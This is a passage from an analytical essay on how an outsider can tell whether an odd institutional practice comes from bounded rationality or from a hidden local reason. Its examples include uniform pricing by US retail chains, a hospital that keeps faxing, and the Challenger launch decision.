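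Economists often assume they know one part of the explanation and infer another. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who could safely assume that the players wanted to win. With some further assumptions, they used the direction of the players' serves to infer what the players believed about their chances. Other economists assume that people's beliefs are accurate and infer their goals. Neither method would work for the hospital's visitor, who knows neither what the manager believes about email nor whether she mainly wants to save money.

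Knowing exactly how someone errs can even make her goals easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person who can approach either of two rewards by risking a fall into a hole. A rational person would move away from the hole whichever reward she preferred, so her move would not show which one she wanted. An optimist would take the risk and go towards the reward she valued more, but an observer has to know that she is an optimist to infer her preference from this.

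Comparing several people can replace some of this knowledge. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies actors who share a goal but differ in how much they care about the future. In the problems its researchers designed, only the correct degrees of patience could explain everyone's behaviour. But with only two actors in a simple problem, they could find goals to fit every combination of patience they tried, and about 40% of those goals gave poor results on new tasks. Two hospital managers who make different choices might likewise have the same goals and different retirement dates, but an observer would need to compare more than two managers to establish this.

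Some researchers supplement the record of what people chose with information about how they chose. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) uses decision times, since people tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. If the response times meet a certain condition, they reveal which option someone prefers without any assumption about the pattern of her random errors. The method in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) has a person demonstrate a task, draws her attention to features she seems to have neglected, and asks her to demonstrate it again. This method still depends on the assumption that she paid more attention to those features the second time.

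### What a rule-maker would need to know

The identification problem also matters to anyone who makes rules for others. Suppose a health ministry finds that 30% of its clinics choose fax over email. Banning fax would harm those clinics if fax suits them better, but help them if they chose it by mistake. The ministry can't tell which is true from the 30% figure alone.

Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, show that a planner in the ministry's position has to know both what people want and how likely they are to err given what they want. The average loss from free choice is the loss from a mistake multiplied by the probability of making it. If a certain kind of clinic would gain €10,000 from using email, and 5% of such clinics choose fax anyway, leaving them free to choose costs an average of €500 per clinic.

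Even knowing how well each method works across the country may not be enough. Suppose fax would work well in 60% of clinics and email in 50%, so that the ministry could guarantee 60% by requiring fax everywhere. If the clinics chose for themselves, the share with a method that works could be anywhere from 10% to 100%, according to a formula by Manski and Sheshinski. For example, suppose both methods work in 10% of clinics and exactly one works in each of the others. Then every clinic ends up with a method that works if they all choose well, but only the 10% where both methods work do if they all choose as badly as possible. Nobody expects clinics to choose that badly, but the ministry can narrow the range only by assuming or learning something about how they choose.

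Manski and Sheshinski complain that behavioural economists often claim to have found the best policy without dealing with this problem. They quote a review in which Bernheim and Taubinsky concede that economists can find it very hard to agree on the right model of behaviour even when they know exactly what people would choose.

### Errors that look like reasons, and reasons that look like errors

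Companies sometimes have an incentive to make their behaviour harder to interpret. *Behavioral Economics as Applied to Firms* (Armstrong and Huck, 2010) describes how a profit-maximising firm can gain by imitating an irrational one. (Mark Armstrong is not the Stuart Armstrong who wrote with Mindermann.) Suppose a bus company has a monopoly in five towns and makes €10 million a year in each. When a rival enters the first town, the company could share the market and make €4 million, or start a price war and lose €1 million. The price war looks foolish because it leaves the company €5 million worse off than sharing. But if it deters rivals from entering the other four towns, it protects €6 million in each, or €24 million in total.

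The plan works only if rivals suspect that the company might fight whatever the cost. The company therefore has to behave as an irrational one would, and an observer who sees only the first price war can't tell which kind it is any more than its rivals can. In an experiment that Armstrong and Huck cite, participants often fought new entrants early in the game or deterred them, though some of the theory's more detailed predictions failed.

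An error can also look like a hidden reason. In one experiment, participants acted as three or four competing firms that repeatedly decided how much to produce. After 25 rounds, the experimenters merged two of the firms. The merged firm had the same costs as each remaining rival, so it would have maximised its profits by producing the same amount as each of them, but it consistently produced more. An economist who assumed that it was maximising its profits would wrongly conclude that the merger had reduced its costs. Follow-up tests suggested that the participants were satisficing, by trying to avoid a fall in their joint profits.

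This mistake could lead a competition authority to conclude that a harmful merger had benefited society overall, because the imagined cost savings could outweigh the loss to customers. It is easy to make because economists seldom see a company's costs directly, and often calculate them from its prices by assuming that it maximises its profits. They can't use that method to detect that the prices are wrong. Armstrong and Huck mention a rare exception: the economist Steven Levitt knew the costs of a business that sold bagels and doughnuts, and found that it predicted demand very well but apparently charged too little.

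### The factory owners who didn't change their pay schemes

It can be hard to choose between the two explanations even after years of research, as in the case of the football factories of Sialkot. Atkin and colleagues consider two possible reasons why owners kept their old pay schemes. The owners may never have thought of rewarding cutters for using a tool like the new die, or they may have thought of it and decided it would cost more than it was worth.

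Both explanations predict that an owner keeps the old pay scheme and leaves the die unused. The researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right by measuring the cost of a new scheme, because that cost depends on relations inside each factory and nobody can observe it directly. Their bonus experiment couldn't tell them either, because the bonus gave workers a reason to demonstrate the die whether or not their employer had ever considered paying them to use it.

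Atkin and colleagues prefer the second explanation, that most owners knew they could change the pay scheme but thought tools like the die were too rare to justify it. This is plausible, because an owner who sees only a 2% chance that a new tool will save him $5,000 a year can expect to gain just $100 a year from a scheme that encourages workers to adopt it. Even a little trouble with his staff would outweigh that. But the researchers acknowledge that they can hardly tell this owner apart from one who never thought of changing the scheme, given the evidence they have.

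One owner did report paying his cutter an extra 100 rupees a day to make up for the slower work, which he described as "not a big deal". But he may not have thought of it himself, because he was in the group of owners to whom the researchers explained the conflict of interest. They also couldn't confirm that he had used the die for at least 1,000 balls. His case is therefore weaker evidence that changing the pay was cheap and that other owners hadn't thought of it.

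Owners who had never thought of changing the pay might need only a suggestion, while those who feared trouble with their workers would need a safer way to change it. But records of what the factories produced and paid can't show which kind of owner is more common. To tell, the researchers would have to make an assumption about how owners think, or find evidence of what the owners had considered before they left the pay unchanged.

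## What further evidence tells the two explanations apart?

Records of output and pay couldn't show why Sialkot's owners kept their old pay schemes, but an experiment might have. A researcher could have suggested to some owners that they reward cutters for using new tools, and changed nothing else. Owners who had never thought of this might have tried it, while those who had already rejected it would probably have kept their old schemes.

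A useful test involves a change that should affect behaviour under one explanation but not the other. Researchers can make the change themselves, wait for it to happen, or compare people whose situations already differ in that respect.

| Test | Prediction if rationality is bounded | Prediction if there is a hidden local reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supply information and leave incentives alone | Behaviour changes once the right person has the facts | Little changes, because insiders already knew |
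| Change one person's incentive and leave information alone | Little changes | Behaviour changes if that person was the obstacle |
| Watch what happens when the rules change | Old habits persist, or people fumble and then improve | Behaviour changes soon after the rule behind it goes |
| Compare high stakes with low | The odd choice is rarer where it costs more | The odd choice is about as common, unless the reason also depends on the stakes |
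| Compare experienced actors with new ones | The odd choice fades with practice | The odd choice persists, or spreads as newcomers learn the reason |
| Check whether the error ever hurts the actor itself | Errors go in both directions | Departures from the benchmark favour the actor |
| Look for records made before anyone criticised the choice | No sign that anybody considered the alternative | The reason appears in the records |

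### Where each test can mislead

The free advice to Indian textile plants tested whether they lacked information, but it is hard to supply information without changing anything else. The Mexican card-payment company's announced reminder built trust as well as reminding owners of the offer, so its effect alone couldn't show whether they had forgotten the offer or distrusted it. At the hospital, a written report on the cost of faxing could change the outpatient manager's incentives, because she might later have to explain to the board why she ignored it. If the report changes nothing, the person who received it may not have had time to read it.

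Paying people can make them more attentive as well as more cooperative. Larger prizes made American owners spend longer on their sales forecasts, but this doesn't show that they previously had a hidden reason to forecast badly. The Sialkot bonuses came with an explanation of the conflict of interest, so a cleaner experiment would have given a third group of owners the explanation without the money.

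If a health ministry lifts a ban on email and hospitals stop faxing within weeks, the ban was probably their reason for faxing. If they keep faxing for years, the cause may be habit, but it may also be a second obstacle, such as specialists who can't receive email, or the time it takes to change contracts, software and training. Israel's supermarkets are easier to interpret because many chose a poor price ending under the new coin rule and then abandoned it, as people do when they are learning.

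Comparing high-stakes decisions with low-stakes ones helps tell the explanations apart only if the hidden reason doesn't get stronger as the stakes rise. A hospital that sends ten times as many referrals could save more by switching to email, but it could also suffer a much larger data breach. People also get less practice at expensive decisions. A company may buy one large rival in a decade but printer paper every month, so it could be better at buying paper even though it thinks much harder about the rival.

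If the hospital's veteran clerks fax more than the new ones do, they may be keeping to a habit, or they may have learned which specialists never read their email. Comparing newcomers with veterans can also overstate how much practice helps, because the people who made the most errors may have left. It helps to follow the same people over time, as Strulov-Shlain did with the Israeli shops.

About a quarter of the Ugandan firms misreported their VAT in a way that cost them money, which is hard to explain as cheating. But whether this was a mistake depends on whose interests the researcher considers. An accountant who leaves out every doubtful purchase costs the firm money but avoids an argument with the tax inspector, so the firm's apparent error could be a sensible choice for him.

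Records from before the criticism are useful because the organisation did not yet have to defend itself. But boards often write their minutes with future critics in mind, and a committee may never record why it obeys a law that everyone knows about. Routine documents written for other purposes can be more informative. If the hospital's files contain a quote that a supplier sent four years ago for encrypted email, somebody once considered using it.

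### A reason that could turn out to be wrong

Anyone who proposes a hidden reason should name it and state a further prediction that nobody has checked yet. Suppose someone defends the hospital's faxing by saying that most specialists can't receive secure email. Then the hospital should already email the few who can. If the records show that it also faxes the clinic next door, which uses the same email system, this reason doesn't fully explain the faxing.

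The defender might then suggest that the hospital wants a paper copy for legal purposes. This new explanation needs its own prediction, such as that somebody keeps the confirmation slips for as long as the law requires. If a cleaner throws them away every Friday, the defender has no evidence left. A visitor who says that nobody ever thought about it needs a prediction too, in this case that the files contain no quotes and that long-serving staff remember no discussions.

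### Bayes' rule and the hospital

A visitor can calculate how much new evidence should change her mind, though it seldom proves either explanation. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.6 probability that a rule she hasn't seen keeps the hospital on fax, and a 0.4 probability that faxing is a routine nobody has examined. A supplier then demonstrates a secure email system to the hospital for free, and the hospital switches within a month.

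If faxing was an unexamined routine, she thinks the chance of such a quick switch was 0.5. If a rule stood in the way, the chance was only 0.05, since a demonstration doesn't repeal a rule, though somebody might have discovered that the rule allows the new system. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

P(routine | switch) = (0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.20/0.23 = 0.87.

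In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such hospitals, faxing is an unexamined routine in 400, and 200 of those switch. A rule requires faxing in the other 600, and 30 of those switch. Of the 230 hospitals that switch, 200 (87%) had an unexamined routine.

The answer depends on where the visitor started:

| Probability of a routine before the demonstration | After a switch | After no switch |
|---|---|---|
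| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.68 |

A switch multiplies the odds of a routine by ten (0.5/0.05), whatever the visitor believed before. This brings people who started at 0.2 and 0.6 much closer together, but someone who was almost sure of a rule should still think a rule more likely. A refusal is weaker evidence, because half the hospitals with an unexamined routine also refuse.

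The visitor also needs to know which hidden reason she is testing. Suppose the rival explanation is that the head of IT doesn't want to pay for the change out of her budget, and the supplier offers free installation along with the demonstration. That removes her objection, so the chance of a switch under that explanation might be 0.4. A switch then raises the probability of a routine only from 0.4 to 0.45, because the same switch is now almost equally likely under both explanations.

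All of this assumes that one of the two explanations is true and that the visitor's estimates are sensible. With real organisations, people dispute both assumptions, and sometimes whether there was anything odd to explain.

### One price in every shop

Economists have had a long argument of this kind about American retail chains. In *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019) found that most food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same price for a product in all their shops, even though the shops' customers and competitors differ widely. They estimated that this costs the median chain $16 million a year in profit.

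Their main analysis covers 1,365 products in 9,415 food shops between 2006 and 2014. In the average chain, a shop near the bottom of the income range serves customers with about $23,100 a year each, and a shop near the top serves customers with about $41,600. Poorer customers tend to be more sensitive to price. Economists measure this sensitivity by the elasticity of demand, *η*, the percentage by which sales change when the price rises by 1%. In the model that DellaVigna and Gentzkow use, a shop makes the most profit when

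price/cost = *η*/(1 + *η*),

where cost means the cost of selling one more unit. For a product that costs $1, a shop with an elasticity of −2.81 should charge $1.55, and a shop with an elasticity of −2.22 should charge $1.82, or 17% more. These are typical figures for the most and least price-sensitive shops in a chain. The actual difference in price was 0.4%.

Chains whose customers are richer on average charge more than other chains, roughly in line with the formula, but they don't charge more in those of their own shops that have richer customers. For the median chain, doing so would have raised profits by 1.6% of revenue, a large gain in a business where DellaVigna and Gentzkow cite an operating margin of about 3%.

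They also followed 114 shops that moved from one chain to another through mergers. The shops kept much the same customers and competitors, but their prices jumped from the old chain's to the new chain's. Local costs and demand therefore can't explain why prices within a chain are so similar. The chain sets the prices, but the merger evidence doesn't show why it sets them that way.

### Inertia, or a cost of changing

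When DellaVigna and Gentzkow asked managers, consultants and industry analysts for an explanation, one of the two most common answers was what they call managerial inertia. A leading consultant told them that when better information systems arrived in the 1990s, firms had to choose whether to improve their price levels and sales or to vary prices from shop to shop, and they chose the first. DellaVigna and Gentzkow compare this with rental car companies that don't vary their prices with a car's mileage, though the companies presumably think hard about other aspects of pricing.

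Other people in the industry described conflicts inside the firm, where some teams would bear the cost of flexible pricing and get little of the benefit. A former executive at a large national retailer said a manager would respond to a clever pricing proposal with "if it doesn't solve my job I don't want your science." The executive thought uniform prices were probably a missed opportunity, but one of many and perhaps one of the smaller ones.

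Managerial inertia, in this sense, includes both explanations the tests are meant to separate. A pricing team that never looked at shop-level demand shows bounded rationality. A manager who blocks the change because it would upset his budget has a hidden local reason, and so does an executive who has more valuable projects.

Chains that would gain more from flexible pricing vary their prices more, which gives some support to inertia. The variation depends on the gain in dollars rather than as a percentage of revenue, as one would expect if changing the system took a fixed amount of management time. But a fixed cost in money would have the same effect. If shop-by-shop pricing cost $20 million a year to run, a chain that stood to gain $90 million should adopt it, and the median chain, with $16 million to gain, should not.

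In an earlier draft of *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow found most support for "managerial fixed costs". In the later version, they favour inertia, which they define as failing to change even when the benefits exceed the ordinary economic costs. The pattern across chains doesn't show which description is right. For cost to justify the median chain's uniform pricing, flexible pricing would have to cost more than $16 million a year. DellaVigna and Gentzkow doubt that the technology would cost that much, because a chain could make large gains by simply multiplying all of a shop's prices by one number based on local income.

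### Would customers object?

The other common answer was that customers would resent paying more than people elsewhere. The British supermarket Asda told the UK's Competition Commission that abandoning its national prices would be "commercial suicide", because it had built its reputation on them. This hidden reason is specific, so we can work out what else should be true if it is correct.

If chains fear that customers will compare prices, those with many shops close together should have the most uniform prices. DellaVigna and Gentzkow found no significant sign of this, but their sample has only a few dozen chains, so the test could have missed a modest effect. Prices also didn't become significantly more uniform over the years in which some chains began to post them online. They also found Safeway, which sells both groceries and petrol, charging $2.94, $3.21 and $3.07 a gallon for petrol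 at three shops in different cities.

They also argue that most of the gain would come from charging different prices in shops far apart, and that few people know what a shop in another city charges. One of their own calculations weakens this argument. Compared with pricing shop by shop, a chain that set the best possible price for each state would still lose about as much as it does now. Much of the gain therefore requires different prices within a state, where more customers might notice. But poorer customers would usually get the discounts, which should make the policy easier to defend.

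Asda may well have been right about its own customers. But DellaVigna and Gentzkow suspect that, for American chains in general, brand image is more often a justification managers give afterwards than the main cause.

### Would flexible prices start a price war?

A chain might charge one price everywhere because this discourages competition. Suppose two chains share a town, and each also has a village to itself. Each sells 1,000 jars of coffee in the town and 1,000 in its village. If a chain cuts its price by 10 cents in the town alone, it loses $100 on jars it would have sold anyway but wins customers worth $150 from its rival. Both chains therefore cut their town prices, no customers switch, and each chain is $100 worse off.

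If each chain has to charge the same price in both places, the cut costs $200 and still brings in only $150, so neither chain makes it. The uniform price therefore protects both chains' profits, even though it looks like a failure to respond to local conditions. This works only if the chains can commit to the uniform price, because each would gain $50 by making an exception for the town.

There is evidence that this could raise profits in some industries. *An Empirical Study of National vs. Local Pricing by Chain Stores* modelled the market for digital cameras and concluded that two leading chains would gain from national prices, while a discount retailer should set prices locally. Adams and Williams (2019) studied home-improvement shops, which set prices by geographic zone, in *Zone Pricing in Retail Oligopoly*. They found that zones soften competition in markets where both firms operate,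 but that Home Depot would gain from finer pricing and Lowe's from coarser pricing, so recommending the same change to both would be bad advice for one of them.

These calculations show what would be profitable, which may not be what the managers had in mind. If grocery chains use uniform prices to avoid price wars, those with more nearby competitors should have more uniform prices. DellaVigna and Gentzkow found no such relationship, and few of the people they interviewed mentioned the idea. The two researchers say they can't rule it out.

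### Could the chains know what to charge?

All these explanations assume that a chain could find the right price for each shop. Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Lin (2019) doubt this in *Prices and Promotions in U.S. Retail Markets*. They used data from 17,184 shops in 81 chains to imitate the analysis a sophisticated retailer could do, and estimated how sensitive each shop's customers were to the prices of 2,000 leading brands.

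For the median brand, only 7.5% of the shop estimates differed clearly from the chain's average in the same local market at the usual 95% standard of certainty, and 21.2% did at a looser 80% standard. Hitsch and colleagues conclude that chains probably charge similar prices because demand is similar across their shops and because the chains can't measure the remaining differences. Managers had often told the researchers that pricing by shop was hard to put into practice.

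If they are right, uniform prices result from bounded rationality but needn't be a mistake, since the chain couldn't have found the missing facts at a worthwhile cost. The argument is strongest for a manager who wants to set the price of each brand in each shop. It is weaker for the crude scheme based on local income, because a chain can learn about a shop from all its products together. Suppose customers in one shop are less price-sensitive than average by 0.3, and the estimate for any one product is typically off by 0.5. That estimate is too imprecise to show the difference. If the errors are unrelated, the average over 100 products is typically off by only 0.05, which is precise enough to show it clearly. Real errors are partly related, so a real chain would learn less.

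Hitsch and colleagues also compared shops within a local market, whereas a chain's richest and poorest shops may be hundreds of miles apart. They found that demand varied more than prices, but left open whether the difference reflects missed profits or measurement error.

### An experiment that questioned the benchmark

The $16 million depends on estimates of how customers respond to prices, and economists usually base these on prices that shops chose. If a shop discounts ice cream just before a hot weekend, sales will rise partly because of the weather, and customers will look more sensitive to price than they are. Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos (2024) avoided this problem with an experiment at a large grocery retailer in the Midwest, reported in *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Cannot Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*. A pricing company set 389,890 random prices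 for 409 products in 82 shops over 35 weeks.

The average elasticity in the experiment was −0.34, whereas standard methods applied to the retailer's ordinary prices gave about −2.0. None of the usual statistical corrections, including the type DellaVigna and Gentzkow used, closed the gap. Bray and colleagues name DellaVigna and Gentzkow's study among those whose conclusions may be unfounded.

An elasticity of −0.34 creates a bigger puzzle than the one it was meant to solve. If it is correct, a shop that raised a price by 20% would lose only about 7% of its sales, and its revenue would rise by about 12%. The formula for the best price would have no solution, because every increase would raise profits. In a 2026 evaluation of the study, The Unjournal's *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Does Not Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*, the reviewer Lars Roemheld calculates that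 a typical grocer could raise its net profit margin from 2–3% to 13–15%. He finds it hard to believe that grocers are missing so much money.

Roemheld suggests that customers may not have noticed the experimental prices, since 93% of the ordinary price changes were temporary discounts. Random increases and decreases would also have left the cost of a full basket about the same, so customers had little reason to go elsewhere. They might respond differently to a shop that raised all its prices. A second, anonymous reviewer thinks the main problem is a model that assumes the same elasticity at every price. Bray and colleagues have since revised the paper and changed "cannot" in the title to "does not".

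DellaVigna and Gentzkow's merger data offer a partial check, because the price differences in them lasted. The data imply an elasticity of about −1.4, compared with −2.0 from the same shops' weekly prices. Uniform pricing may still cost the chains money, but the $16 million figure is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests.

Before the experiment, this retailer charged the same prices in all its shops. With outside help, it then posted different prices for hundreds of products in 82 shops and reviewed them every week. At least for this company, technical difficulty can't have been the main obstacle to varying prices between shops.

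### Who decides, and what else they can change

*Multi-establishment Firms, Pricing and the Propagation of Local Shocks* (García-Lembergman, 2025) examines the fall in American house prices between 2007 and 2011. A county's food prices fell by about 1.4% when house prices fell by 10% in distant counties served by the same retail chains. To check that the county's own economy wasn't responsible, the study compared shops of different chains within the same county.

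When customers in an important market have less to spend, chains evidently lower the price for everyone. This fits the consultant's story that firms worked on their price levels and neglected differences between shops. García-Lembergman also cites research showing that chains pass state taxes on cigarettes, liquor and soft drinks on in full through local prices, so they can charge different prices in different states when the reason is a visible cost. Customers may also forgive a tax more easily than a higher profit margin.

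Another possibility is that economists have been studying the wrong decision-maker. In Chicago Booth Review's *Who Sets Supermarket Prices?* (2026), Pradeep Chintagunta describes research on companies that own several chains. These companies often divide the country into zones and let a regional division set the prices in each. Within a zone, chains with the same owner tend to charge the same price, unless one is a discounter. He says that prices judged by zone are still not optimal but are "much closer to optimal" than earlier studies found. He gives no figure in the interview, so it is unclear how much of the $16 million this would remove.

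Chintagunta also describes a merger of two parent companies. The new company inherited both sets of zones, which overlapped, so some of its shops were competing with one another. The company took about two years to redraw the zones. A company that reviewed its zones regularly would have had good reason to act sooner, although combining two firms' staff and computers can easily take that long.

Chintagunta's work on soft-drink taxes suggests a more specific hidden reason. When a city introduced such a tax, some companies left the shelf price alone and added the tax at the till. He thinks they wanted to keep using the same advertisements and app prices across the whole zone. If so, companies whose zone is a single city should be more willing to change the shelf price. He reports that companies behaved quite differently, but doesn't say whether the differences followed this pattern.

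A chain can also adjust which products it stocks, not just its prices. Ozhegova (2023), in *Assortment Choice and Market Power under Uniform Pricing*, points out that a shop that can't raise the price of a popular product can replace it with a more expensive one. Kim and Navarrete (2026), in *Lack of Uniform Prices or Lack of Uniform Retailers?*, looked at cereal, coffee and eggs in American cities. Where average income was $10,000 higher, the same chain charged about 2.3% more for the same eggs and no more for the same coffee, but stocked about 10% more kinds of coffee.

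This weakens the idea that chains are unaware of local differences, because someone is choosing to stock more coffees in richer cities. But it doesn't explain why egg prices vary and coffee prices don't. Eggs might cost more to supply in some places, in which case the difference has little to do with what customers will pay.

### Which explanations survive

Simple ignorance is hard to believe, because companies that set prices by zone, pass on local taxes and choose products for local customers must know that their shops differ. But they may not know how much money they could make by setting prices to reflect those differences, since few have tried.

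Brand image is a weak explanation for uniform pricing by American grocery chains as a group, though it may be right for a company such as Asda that advertises national prices. Softer competition remains plausible for cameras and home improvement, but its main prediction failed for groceries. The difficulty of measuring demand is a good reason not to set a separate price for every brand in every shop, but it doesn't justify charging the same in a rich suburb as in a poor town unless the true difference in demand is much smaller than DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimate.

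That leaves inertia as the most likely reason for whatever loss is real. It is still unclear how much of that loss comes from people who haven't looked and how much from people who have looked and would gain nothing by acting. A parent company with many regional divisions could find out by giving some divisions, chosen at random, a ready-made list of prices adjusted for local income, and promising others a share of any extra profit. If the lists alone changed prices, the divisions had probably lacked information or time. If only the promise did, their staff may have known what to do but had no reason to do it. But the promise might also have made them think about the question for the first time, so the company should start by asking its pricing staff to write down what they think each shop should charge.

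## When should an outsider stop looking for a reason, and does a reason excuse?

Finding out why a retail chain charges the same prices in all its stores could take a large experiment, and few odd practices are worth that much trouble. Anyone who wants to change a practice has to decide how much effort to put into finding out what it is for.

Suppose a new administrator at the hospital discovers that two clerks must sign every referral. Dropping the rule would save work worth €10,000. But if the rule serves a purpose she can't see, such as deterring a fraud that happened before she arrived, dropping it would cost €100,000. An inquiry that settled the question would cost €5,000. If there is a 20% chance of a hidden purpose, dropping the rule at once is worth, on average and in thousands of euros,

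0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12.

Inquiring first is worth 0.8 × 10 − 5 = 3, because she then drops the rule only if it has no purpose. If the chance of a hidden purpose is only 2%, inquiring first is worth 4.8 and dropping the rule at once is worth 7.8, so she should drop it without asking.

The inquiry is better than dropping the rule at once when the chance of a hidden purpose is above 5%, because the average loss it prevents is then more than the 5 it costs. At 2%, Chesterton's advice to find out why a fence was built before removing it would be too cautious. Above 50%, she does best to leave the rule alone.

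She could also suspend the rule for a month and watch what happens. Suppose running this trial means a loss of 1 and, if the rule has a purpose, a further loss of 10 before someone notices and restores it.

| Course | 2% chance of a hidden purpose | 20% chance | 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the rule at once | 7.8 | −12 | −56 |
| Inquire first | 4.8 | 3 | −1 |
| Try a month without it | 8.6 | 5 | −3 |
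| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trial works here because any harm shows up quickly and somebody can stop it. But if a rule deters a fraud that someone would attempt once in ten years, suspending the rule for a month has less than a 1% chance of revealing the problem. A hospital also can't lawfully allow unencrypted email for a month to test whether the ban matters.

Real inquiries sometimes miss things. If hers would uncover a real purpose nine times in ten, inquiring when the chance of a hidden purpose is 20% is worth 1 instead of 3. If she inquires and finds nothing, that chance falls to 2.4% (0.02/0.82). A second inquiry of the same kind would cost 5 to prevent an average loss of about 2.2, so she should stop looking and drop the rule. She will do harm in about one such case in 40, but that would be bad luck rather than a mistake.

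### Explaining, justifying and excusing

An outsider who finds a reason still has to judge it. The British philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished justifying an action from excusing it. To justify an action is to accept responsibility for it and argue that it was right, while to excuse it is to admit that it was bad but argue that the person who did it wasn't fully to blame.

A reason may explain a choice without justifying or excusing it. A hospital that refuses to use ordinary email because the law forbids it has a justification. A clerk who trusts confirmation slips because his colleagues taught him to has a fair excuse if a referral goes missing. A head of IT who blocks a change to protect her budget may have neither, even though her reason completely explains the choice. Accident investigators who follow the local rationality principle look for explanations, and they can find one for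 a choice that nobody would defend.

### The decision to launch Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had burned through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C).

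NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, rejected their reasoning. His colleague George Hardy said that the advice appalled him but that he wouldn't launch against it. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager then told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the managers approved the launch.

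The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident concluded that Thiokol had reversed its position at NASA's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer", which is a hidden local reason. The commission also found a failure to pass on information. Four senior officials, including the launch director, testified that nobody had told them about Thiokol's objections.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first held a similar view but gave it up. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she picked the three most controversial of NASA's apparent rule violations and found that all three complied with NASA's rules. For example, Mulloy had repeatedly "waived" a launch constraint on the boosters, which the commissioners took to mean that he had ignored it. But at NASA a constraint required an extra review before launch, and a waiver was the signed record of an exception that engineers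 had made after that review.

Vaughan calls what happened the normalisation of deviance. After a flight damaged an O-ring, engineers analysed the damage, judged it an acceptable risk and flew again. When the shuttle came back safely, the damage became a precedent for accepting the same or a little more next time. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves prepared the charts that supported these decisions. Reviewers higher up rarely saw any doubts, because day-long arguments at the lowest level were reduced to two pages and ten minutes at the top. For example, the commission's records show that an 18-page briefing in early 1985 included a warning that cold made leaks past the O-rings more likely, but the one-page version for headquarters didn't mention temperature.

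Vaughan read far more than the commissioners had time for, including interviews with people they never called. Of the 15 working engineers on the teleconference, the commissioners heard only the seven who had opposed the launch. But she is too hard on them at least once. In a 1977 memo, Leon Ray of NASA called it unacceptable to leave the booster design unchanged. Vaughan writes that the commission's report misquoted him as saying that the design itself was unacceptable. The report does summarise the engineers' view that way at the start of its chapter on the joint's history, but it gives Ray's words correctly a few pages later.

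### Does her account let everyone off?

When Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, Boisjoly objected, "You make us sound like puppets." Allinson (1998) develops this complaint in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*. He quotes Vaughan's statement that the decision was unlikely to have been different, given the participants' cultures, and concludes that she relieves everyone present of responsibility. He also argues that following the rules did not justify the managers' silence towards their superiors, because an emergency can require people to break rules.

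Allinson is right that obeying a rule doesn't make a choice right. But Vaughan can explain why the launch seemed normal to most of those involved without showing that they had no alternative. The events of that evening suggest they had one. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at the same NASA centre as Mulloy, advised his boss, Stanley Reinartz, to alert the shuttle programme's manager, Arnold Aldrich. Reinartz decided not to. Lovingood worked under the same rules and pressures, so those can't have made silence inevitable.

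Allinson's better argument is about the burden of proof. Lund testified that Thiokol usually had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that this time his team tried to prove the motor would fail and couldn't. Allinson points out that nobody can prove a launch completely unsafe, so failing to do so is no evidence of safety. In terms of the administrator's problem, NASA would keep the rule only if the engineers proved that it had a purpose.

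### What could they have found out?

Whether the launch was a mistake or just bad luck depends on which facts each person could have found. The managers looked only at the temperatures of flights with damaged O-rings and saw no pattern. The commission included the undamaged flights too, and found damage on 3 of the 20 flights with O-rings at 66°F or above and on all 4 flights with O-rings at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest was about 1 in 300.

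The commissioners already knew that cold was the likely cause, and they could draw the line between warm and cold after seeing the data. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly, argue that Thiokol's engineers could not have produced this comparison that night. The engineers had calculated O-ring temperatures for only two earlier flights with damage, and they also suspected other causes, such as the putty in the joints and the pressure of a leak test. In September 1985, Boisjoly had asked for data that included launch temperatures, but he received none.

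Boisjoly's defence is a good one, although he has an obvious stake in it. Robison and his co-authors hold people responsible for what they knew or could and should have known, and the engineers had tried to find out. By the same standard, whoever failed to answer the request is harder to excuse, since four months was enough time to collect the figures.

The managers could also have waited. Thiokol had said in an earlier call that day that NASA should delay until noon or the afternoon, and NASA had already delayed Challenger three times. Investigators quoted Mulloy as objecting that it would be impossible to launch until April. That might have been a serious objection to adopting 53°F as a permanent limit, but it was a much weaker reason not to wait a day or two to examine the evidence.

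The officials above them have a better excuse for that night, because nobody told them. Several said they would have stopped the launch had they known, but people can easily believe this of themselves after a disaster. William Lucas, the director of Mulloy's centre, testified that he would have objected if he had known how strongly the engineers opposed the launch. But he admitted hearing that morning that some people at Thiokol had initially advised against launching below 53°F, and he didn't pass it on. In August 1985, headquarters had also received an account of the O-ring damage that the commission considered detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight.

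### What American courts refuse to judge

Courts face the same problem when shareholders sue a company's directors over a decision that went badly. In the United States they apply the business judgment rule, a presumption that the directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless the shareholders rebut that presumption, a court won't judge whether a decision with some rational business purpose was wise.

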